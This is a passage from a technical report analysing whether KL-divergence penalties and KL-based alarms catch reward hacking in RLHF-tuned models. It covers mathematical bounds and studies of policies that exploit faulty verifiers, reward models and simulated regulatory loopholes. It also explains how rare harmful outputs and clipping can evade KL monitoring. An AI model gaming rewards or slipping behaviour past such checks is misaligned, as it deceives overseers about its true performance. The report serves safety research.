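A score with no maximum needs a condition on its tails. Suppose it has a normal distribution under the reference, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From the formula for the optimal policy, no policy can make $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ larger than $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{f/\beta}]$, which for a normal score is $m+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The average therefore rises by at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This is true for every beta, and the beta that makes the limit tightest gives

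$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-m \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The square-root growth that Bai and colleagues saw in the proxy reward is thus the fastest possible for a normally distributed score. At 50 nats the limit is ten standard deviations, so this bound also rules out almost nothing.

Both limits apply to averages over prompts. An average KL distance of 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 0.1 nats on every prompt, or from zero on 999 prompts and 100 nats on one.

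### A response that was one in a million

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain harmful response once in a million samples. Tuning makes it more common and leaves all other responses in their old proportions. The table shows the KL distance for several outcomes, along with the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]-1.$$

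| Harmful response after tuning | KL distance (nats) | Largest change Pinsker allows | Forward KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 5 points | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 20 points | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 73 points | 0.11 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.2 | No limit | 0.69 | 250,000 |

At a KL distance of 0.08 nats, the harmful response is 10,000 times more common than before. A developer might not measure the 0.08 nats, because more than a third of 100-response batches don't contain the harmful response. In those batches, the k1 estimate is −0.01 nats and the k3 estimate is almost exactly zero.

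The policy that gives harmful responses half the time has a KL distance of 6.2 nats from the reference. Best-of-1,000 sampling, which only picks among ordinary responses, has nearly the same distance, 5.9 nats. The chi-squared divergence differs far more between the two. For best-of-n it is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$, or about 500 when n is 1,000, and for the harmful policy it is about 500 times larger.

The table also provides a guarantee. A lemma in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that sorting responses into two groups cannot raise the KL divergence. It follows that no policy at 0.08 nats can give this response more than about 1% of the time, whatever probabilities it assigns to the others. The guarantee strengthens only slowly for rarer responses, because raising a response from a small probability $q$ to a larger but still small $p$ requires about $p\log(p/q)-p$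 nats, which grows only logarithmically as $q$ shrinks. If the reference gave the response once in a trillion samples instead of once in a million, raising it to 1% would require 0.22 nats instead of 0.08.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The limit for normal scores is useful only if the reward model's errors behave like normally distributed ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that there can be no limit when the errors behave differently. They write the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, as it does for financial returns.

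Suppose the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. The theorem states that for any average reward, however high, and any KL distance, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that distance. To construct one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions. The average reward then rises by at least about $c$, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now score more than $t$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference's probability of exceeding $t$, the KL distance is about

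$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log\bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this distance shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, let the probability of a reward above $t$ be $1/t^3$ and let $c$ be 10. With the threshold at 1,000, the policy gives extreme responses 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL distance is 0.15 nats. With the threshold at 100,000, extreme responses make up 0.01% of the output and the average rises by the same amount, but the distance is 0.002 nats. Under an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the distance would approach 10 nats instead of zero as the threshold rises.

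Nearly all of such a policy's responses are ordinary responses from the reference policy. If true value has a light tail, the average true value of the policy's responses must approach the reference policy's average as the KL distance shrinks, so the whole gain in proxy reward is error. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" in the paper's title.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary training with a KL penalty, both the reward and the KL distance would more often grow. They worry more about runs that cap the distance or hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. When the distance is fixed, a policy can gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other responses get worse.

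When true value and error are independent and both have light tails, the opposite happens, and the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as beta approaches zero. The printed proof is circular at its last step, but for sufficiently light tails, such as normal ones, the result follows directly from independence. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{(\text{value}+\text{error})/\beta}$, which is the product of one factor for value and one for error. With independent errors, the policy therefore favours valuable responses exactly as it would if the reward model made no mistakes.

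To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence it found got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

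The rare-output problem therefore does not apply equally to every exploit. Learning a fluent bad habit that the reference shows once in a million samples adds little KL, while learning to produce a meaningless string that the reference would practically never produce adds a lot.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments to a failure of the other condition, since a reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of true quality. Light tails do not explain the fall. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for mediocre responses and absent for excellent ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and true quality stays mediocre however strongly the policy is optimized for score. It is also not certain that the errors are light-tailed, because the search for exploits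 was far from exhaustive and a roughly normal distribution of rewards only suggests it.

### Chi-squared divergence and the reward model's accuracy

In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the KL distance from 0.15 to 0.002 nats but increased the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 10 million. The chi-squared divergence rises so sharply because it averages the square of the probability ratio, which also makes it the natural measure of whether a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

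Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the reward model's score and $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The average error on the policy's responses equals the average of $w$ times the error on the reference's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its factors, so

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-r]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}.$$

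The second factor is the reward model's typical error on text like its training data, provided the labellers judged samples from the reference. The first factor is the most that tuning can magnify that error. Suppose the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million response by 1 point and scores every other response correctly. Its typical error is then 0.001. If the policy gives that response 1% of the time, the first factor is about 10, so the bound is about 0.01, which is almost exactly the actual average error.

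A more accurate reward model improves the guarantee from a KL limit much less than the guarantee from a chi-squared limit. Suppose better training data reduce the overrated responses from one in a million to one in a trillion. Under a KL limit of 0.08 nats, the share of these responses in the worst possible policy's output falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Under a chi-squared limit of 100, it falls from 1% to 0.001%.

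Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a training method that uses a chi-squared penalty. They measure how well the comparisons cover a policy by averaging $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, which gives one plus the chi-squared divergence. With a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed for a good result can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. They prove that with a chi-squared penalty this number depends only on the coverage of whichever policy the developer hopes to match, so the data need not cover bad policies.

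Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, and the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(w+\log w\big) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

As in DPO, the constant cancels when the loss compares two responses, so the only change is to replace $\log w$ with $w+\log w$. The logarithm has to remain because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from the policy. For large $w$ the new term dominates, so a response's weight grows roughly in proportion to its reward divided by beta instead of exponentially.

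In the three-response example from the start of the report, the reference produces response C 1% of the time, and the KL penalty with beta at 0.25 raised that to 99%. The combined penalty at the same beta gives C 9%, B 68% and A 23%. If C is worthless, average quality is 0.68 with the combined penalty instead of 0.01. If C really is worth 3 points, the average is 0.95 instead of 2.98, so the combined penalty gives up most of the gain, because it restrains rare responses equally whether they are excellent or bad.

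The new loss is also difficult to use in practice on long responses, because it contains the probability ratio itself. A log-ratio of 40 nats, modest for a response of several hundred tokens, corresponds to a ratio above $10^{17}$. The proof also assumes that labellers' choices reflect a single reward for each response, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, such as cyclic ones (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee.

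Chi-squared bounds also stop being informative at the KL distances where most runs end. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so the bound multiplies the reward model's typical error by at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error is 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 for every policy beyond 4.6 nats. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises this threshold only to 9.2 nats.

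### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared divergence differently, by asking what makes a faulty reward a reasonable proxy. Their answer is that it should correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. An agent that maximises average speed could block motorway on-ramps, according to Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

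Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and a few lines of algebra show how such a bound arises. Let $\rho$ be the correlation and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus a leftover part with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, tuning can raise the average of the leftover part by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. What remains of the gain in proxy reward must come from the true reward:

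$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

A stronger correlation therefore permits a weaker penalty, but the permitted distances are still short. If the proxy reward is normally distributed and training reweights the base policy by the exponential of that reward, then $1+\chi^2 = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The bound then guarantees an improvement only up to a KL distance of about 0.9 nats for a correlation of 0.8, and about 1.8 nats for a correlation of 0.95.

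Their second proposed change is to penalise differences in how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action, rather than differences in actions alone. An agent in traffic can alter a few actions slightly and end up in situations the base policy never reached. They train a separate network to estimate the difference, and tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in preference tuning of a language model. Penalising visited situations gave more true reward than penalising actions in all four settings, and chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that their own theorem also covers a KL penalty on visited situations, so that change alone would not protect against heavy-tailed errors.

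Any bound of this type measures improvement relative to the base policy, so it is of little use when the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address tasks that have no good base policy. They correct the reward function itself, using comparisons between the tuned policy's behaviour and that of a mediocre reference policy.

### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference policy in preference tuning is usually a model trained to predict what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a tuned policy can be close to such an imitation but far from the people, even when the people are close to the imitation. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitation is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The people's behaviour is then 0.01 nats from the imitation. A tuned policy that copies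 the imitation exactly is at a distance of zero from it, but at an infinite distance from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they would never take.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It predicts the demonstrator's behavior by taking a weighted average over every computable hypothesis, with more initial weight on shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts behavior that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The variant's program is longer only by the few instructions that describe the event and the goal. No past observation can distinguish the two, so the variant keeps its weight relative to the original.

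If the additional instructions take 50 bits, the twins together hold at least $2^{-50}$ of the total weight. A policy that follows the twins is at most about 35 nats from the imitator over its entire future, however long that is. More demonstrations before the event affect the argument only by using up the simple events that have not happened yet, and the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly. A KL budget that allows those 35 nats would also allow the policy to pursue a faulty reward almost maximally, even if no demonstrator would ever have behaved that way.

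An ideal imitator of this kind cannot be computed, and it is not known how closely language models resemble one. The researchers fine-tuned a policy with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B's base model. They report that the policy exploited the base model's tendency to give simple behaviours some probability, with a result they call bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's most important step, that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe. Systems at the time were also too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

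They propose changing the reference rather than replacing KL with a looser measure. A 1% limit on total variation, the largest difference in probability that two policies give any set of outcomes, would let a policy take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the reference were a perfect copy of people who never take it. A limit on KL distance would forbid the action entirely in that case. The new reference would be an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't exclude. That imitator is also intractable without approximation, so they could not test it.

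### Which direction registers an invented response

The forward KL column in the one-in-a-million table hardly changes, because the reference almost never gives the harmful response. Li and colleagues analyse the general case, in which a policy keeps the reference's behaviour with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and produces a new kind of response with probability $\varepsilon$. As the new responses become less plausible under the reference, reverse KL grows without limit, but forward KL never exceeds $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.05 nats when $\varepsilon$ is 5%.

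They illustrate this with normal distributions in place of language models. The reference has one peak with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy adds a second peak six standard deviations away, with 5% of the probability. Forward KL is 0.05 nats and reverse KL is 0.70. When the reference has two peaks and the policy drops one, forward KL is 8.3 nats and reverse KL is 0.69. The two directions are therefore sensitive to different faults, but reverse KL alone barely distinguishes these two cases because it is about 0.7 nats in both.

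Real tuning also changes ordinary responses, often harmlessly. The researchers imitated this by shifting the policy's main peak, then compared the divergences with and without the invented peak.

| Harmless shift (standard deviations) | Forward KL without → with the invented peak (nats) | Reverse KL without → with the invented peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.82 |
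| 1.0 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 1.16 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 → 2.05 | 2.00 → 2.62 |

A shift of half a standard deviation is enough to make the invented peak hard to notice in forward KL. In reverse KL, the peak still adds about 0.6 nats at the largest shift, which is easy to see next to 2 nats. But many tuned policies reach tens of nats, and at that scale the differences between random seeds would hide it.

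Subtracting one divergence from the other nearly removes the harmless shift, leaving between 0.57 and 0.65 nats in every row. The difference would be a convenient detector if tuning only shifted responses, but preference tuning also commonly makes them less varied. The researchers point out that a change in variety, in either direction, also makes the two divergences differ, even when the policy invents nothing.

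They also measured forward and reverse KL on real models. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on each of two rewards separately, one for correct mathematics and one for answers under 200 tokens. The brevity reward encourages a bare guess, which the original model almost never gives. Reverse KL per token was higher for the brevity policy (4.18 nats) than for the correctness policy (1.01), but forward KL per token was lower (0.15 versus 0.68). Across both sizes of Qwen3 and four pairs of rewards, reverse KL per token was always higher for the reward that encouraged a shortcut.

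Dividing KL distance by response length can change which policy looks further from the reference. A policy trained for brevity can end up writing nine-token answers, which at 4.18 nats per token total about 38 nats. A correct 200-token solution at 1.01 nats per token totals about 200 nats. The usual KL distance, which is measured over whole responses, would therefore make the policy that solves the problems look much further out of distribution than the one that guesses.

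### Prompt shift and clipped log-ratios

All of these distances compare the two policies on the same prompts. A reward model can also fail because the prompts have changed since the labellers worked, and then the KL distance can be zero. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that keeps the two causes apart. It limits the gap between the penalised reward a developer measures and the one that a perfect reward model and an exact KL penalty would give. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

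$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{policy}}\,\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses per prompt, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $\ell$ is a response's log-ratio, which the software clips to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

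The middle term is the chi-squared bound with the prompts included. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on how the prompts differ from those the labellers saw. If medical questions made up 1% of the labelled prompts but make up half of the prompts in use, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 5, so the reward model's typical error could be five times as large even before tuning. $C_{\text{policy}}$ is $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ for the prompt where the policy has moved furthest, whereas KL distance averages over prompts. Because the two factors multiply, a chi-squared divergence of 100 on that prompt means the error could be about 50 times as large instead of 5. A developer can't calculate the term directly, because $L$ can't be determined from comparisons between pairs of responses.

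The first and last terms of the bound depend on the clipping threshold, $\tau$. Developers clip log-ratios because a few extreme values can make the estimated penalty very noisy. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, 95% confidence, beta at 0.1 and $\tau$ at 20, the first term is 0.35, a third of the reward's range. Lowering $\tau$ to 5 reduces it to 0.14, but the last term then grows by up to 0.1 for each additional nat that clipping removes per response on average. More data does not reduce the last term. The researchers show that the best threshold for this bound clips a set fraction of responses, in this case the 14% with the largest log-ratios.

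That rule suits estimating an average objective but would be poor at catching a rare harmful output. If the reference policy gives a harmful response one time in a million and the tuned policy gives it 1% of the time, that response has a log-ratio of 9.2, and every other response has one of about −0.01. Clipping the top 14% puts the threshold near 0.01 and removes almost all of the penalty on the harmful response. Even a fixed threshold of 5 halves the measured distance from 0.08 to 0.04 nats. If the tuned policy gives the harmful response half the time, the same threshold lowers the measured distance from 6.2 nats to 2.2.

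## Do models at the same KL distance behave alike?

A developer can use KL distance as an alarm by treating any policy beyond a chosen threshold as suspect. Testing the alarm requires policies at similar distances, a measure of quality that training did not optimise, and the rates of missed alarms (bad policies inside the threshold) and false alarms (good policies outside it). The alarm works only if bad policies usually lie further from the reference than good ones. The evidence suggests that they often do within one training setup, but not reliably when the training method or the reward changes.

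A common summary of the two error rates is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the three best language-model judges in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.82 and wrongly flagged 35% of harmless cases. *RH-Detect* also warns that pooling cases from several sources can make a detector look better than it is, if one source supplies easy bad cases and another supplies easy good ones. Similarly, a test that mixed early checkpoints of good runs with late checkpoints of bad ones would make KL distance look more informative than it is.

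### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the previously updated policy. Even choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL distance of only 10 nats, so a KL threshold suited to PPO could miss a best-of-n policy that is well past its peak gold reward.

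A short calculation separates the KL distance that a policy needs for its proxy reward from the rest. For any policy $\pi$, let $\pi_c$ be the reference reweighted by $e^{c\,r}$, with $c$ chosen so that the two policies have the same average proxy reward. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c).$$

When $\pi$ and $\pi_c$ have the same average proxy reward, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)$, because $\log(\pi_c/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is $c\,r$ plus a constant for each prompt and so has the same average under both policies. The first term is the smallest distance from the reference at which any policy can reach that average reward. The second comes from changes that did not raise the average proxy reward.

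Best-of-n has a KL distance only slightly larger than the minimum needed for its gain in proxy reward. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24 standard deviations above the average. That gain requires at least 5.3 nats, and the actual distance is 5.9. If a PPO policy reached the same proxy reward at 50 nats, about 45 of those nats would come from changes that the gain didn't require.

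Those other changes may be harmless. Suppose a response has ten places where the reference policy chooses equally among ten equally good phrasings, and the tuned policy always uses the same one in each. The KL distance rises by $10\log 10$, or 23 nats, but this is a false alarm because no reader would mind the change. Gao and colleagues give this kind of drift, which is unrelated to reward, as one reason not to use KL distance to compare optimisation methods. Their other reason is that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance, as when a one-in-a-million response became 10,000 times more common at a KL distance of 0.08 nats. A check based on KL distance could miss such a change.

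Proxy reward was a better scale than KL distance for comparing PPO with best-of-n, because their gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against it. PPO still needed more proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. The clean trends in KL distance described earlier each come from a single optimisation method. Changing how reinforcement learning is regularised can also change the curve, as Ackermann and colleagues found with gradient regularisation.

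### Honest and cheating answers with the same reward

Two responses can also earn the same reward when only one of them is honest. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study this in training on verifiable rewards, where the program that checks answers sometimes accepts a wrong one. They start from a known property of the optimal policy. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another response to the same prompt cancels the normalising constant:

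$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference for any beta. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the general formula to show the opposite case, where the reference gives two outputs equal probability. The proxy reward alone then determines which output is more likely, so the worse one becomes more common if the proxy overrates it.

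Raising beta therefore does not change the ratio of cheating to honest answers among the accepted answers to a prompt. In the idealised model of training described earlier, stopping early does not change it either, because each update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

Policies at the same KL distance can also differ in how often their answers are correct. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt, and training produces a policy that gives only accepted answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Its KL distance is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, regardless of how many accepted answers are correct. The tuned policy is right 99% of the time if 1% of the accepted answers were wrong, but only 10% of the time if 90% were wrong.

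Cheating can still become more common across a whole set of prompts. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of answers to an easy prompt, and 5% of those accepted answers are wrong. It accepts 10% of answers to a hard prompt, and half of those are wrong. Pooled over both prompts, 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If training raises both acceptance rates to 100% without changing either prompt's share of wrong answers, the pooled figure rises to 27.5%, because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted answers instead of a ninth. In the researchers' setting, this effect alone would raise the pooled figure by 5.7 percentage points, so they measured cheating separately for each prompt.

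### When training departs from the optimum

Real training changes the ratio because every prompt uses the same network. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on others. Training raises that answer's probability across prompts when the checker accepts it and lowers the probability when the checker rejects it.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. There were 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points,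 averaged over prompts and ten random seeds.

| Training method | Learning rate | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | The same wrong answer accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients with Adam | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients with Adam | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

The more prompts shared a wrong answer, the more cheating remained or grew. This effect almost disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the network, which is good evidence that sharing parameters causes it. But whether cheating grows or shrinks also depends on the learning rate. At 0.01 with Adam, cheating increased even when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt. At 0.001, when all prompts shared a wrong answer, the final share of cheating ranged from 2% to 56% across seeds.

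A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference's ratio, which sometimes made the policy worse. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, training without a penalty removed most of the cheating. Raising beta to 0.3 brought the cheating share back to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The study also compared two repairs to a checker that made both kinds of mistake. The first removed one wrong answer that the checker accepted on all 64 prompts, and the second removed 64 wrong answers that it accepted on one prompt each. At the higher of two learning rates, true accuracy was 38 percentage points higher after the first repair than after the second. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no problem.

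These experiments compare checkers and training settings rather than policies matched on KL distance. The model is also tiny, and the researchers deliberately taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. They present their explanation of cheating in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Robot policies at similar distances

A robotics experiment comes closer to a matched test. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In some runs the reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from camera images, and in others it came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They measured outcomes from the simulator's state, which Robometer has no access to, and counted a wrong-object failure when the robot opened the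 upper drawer and did not complete the task.

The training algorithm adjusted its learning rate to keep the KL divergence of each update near a target, so runs of equal length ended at similar distances. The table shows the changes in outcomes and the average KL divergence per decision from the initial policy, with its range across runs. The "earlier-tuned" starting policy had already been trained with learned rewards. The verifier is a classifier that the researchers trained on correct outcome labels.

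| Starting policy | Reward | KL per decision (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Robometer | 2.46 (2.23–2.78) | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Supervised | Task completion | 2.33 (2.11–2.70) | +14.5 | +1.9 |
| Earlier-tuned | Robometer | 2.15 (2.03–2.25) | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Earlier-tuned | Robometer × verifier | 2.38 (2.25–2.48) | +15.5 | −0.6 |
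| Earlier-tuned | Verifier only | 2.45 (2.22–2.54) | +15.9 | −1.1 |

From the supervised starting point, the Robometer and task-completion rewards led to almost the same range of KL distances, but wrong-object failures rose about five times as much with Robometer. A threshold of about 2.2 nats, low enough to flag all eight Robometer runs, would also flag the average task-completion run.

For policies trained from the earlier-tuned starting point, using a KL threshold to flag bad outcomes would do worse than chance, because the policies trained with the verifier moved further and had better outcomes. A threshold of 2.3 nats would flag none of the Robometer policies, but it would flag the average policy trained with either of the other two rewards.

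In the Robometer runs from this starting point, wrong-object failures did rise with distance. Between the first and last of four checkpoints, the average distance rose from 0.46 to 2.15 nats, and the increase in wrong-object failures grew from 0.7 to 3.8 points. But the gain in success also grew, from 1.1 to 8.4 points, so stopping earlier would have lost some of that gain. When the researchers multiplied Robometer's score by the verifier's, the policy moved slightly further with no increase in wrong-object failures at any checkpoint.

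All of these policies improved at the task, so none is degenerate. The robot study therefore tests whether KL distance reveals a specific unwanted behavior, and provides less evidence about whether KL distance reveals a general collapse. The study also measures divergence over the steps of a movement, so its values are not comparable with those for whole text responses.

### Which behaviour the reward favours

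The formula for the optimal policy explains why similar distances can hide different behaviour. Sort the reference policy's outputs into classes, such as successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. When beta is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is about $1 + r/\beta$, so the probability of class $c$ becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

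A class of outputs becomes more likely if its average reward is above the overall average. Under the same approximation, the KL distance in the idealised model of training depends only on beta and the variance of the reward, not on whether good or bad outputs get the high scores.

Robometer gave the supervised policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32. Both successes and wrong-object failures should therefore have become more common, and they did. Robometer's AUROC was only 0.54 for telling successes from wrong-object failures. It was 0.85 in an ordinary test, telling successes from all failures, because most failures were easy to recognise.

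Luo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a check that a developer can run before training. It labels the initial policy's attempts by outcome, scores them with the reward model, and flags the reward if wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. They applied the check to three arrangements of a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block. It flagged one arrangement, where training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. Wrong-object stacks disappeared in the other two. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies where they applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

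The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and doesn't require measuring KL. But someone has to know which failure to look for and label examples of it. Reweighting the initial policy's attempts also can't predict behaviour that that policy has never shown.

### Loopholes already within the reference's reach

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to propose strategies in simulated regulatory systems, including airline ticketing and pharmaceutical patents. Of their 72 environments, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They rewarded the model for good outcomes under the rules and did not tell it to look for loopholes, but it still rediscovered 61% of the known ones.

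One of their tests made an environment's scoring rules deduct 20 times the normal points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. The model still found most of the historical loopholes under this penalty, which is separate from a KL penalty. A larger deduction delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a KL penalty in three of the historical environments. Without a penalty, the model found 70% of the known loopholes on average. At five values of beta from 0.001 to 0.5, it found between 67% and 73%, with no consistent trend. Results in each environment move in steps of 10 points, so a single step in one environment shifts the average by about 3 points, and no penalised run differed from the unpenalised run by more than that.

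This is only weak evidence against KL penalties. The comparison run lasted ten rounds, and beta may have little effect on distance in a short run. The measure also counts any loophole the model finds at least once during training, so it would not show whether a penalty made loopholes rarer without eliminating them.

The model before reinforcement learning provides a stronger reason to doubt that a KL limit would have prevented the discovery of loopholes. Given the same total number of attempts, it found 54% of the known loopholes across all 32 historical environments. Its KL distance from the reference is zero, so a limit on distance could not have excluded those strategies. In the three-environment test, making the model's samples less varied produced the largest reduction, lowering the average from 70% to 57%.

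### A good policy far from the reference

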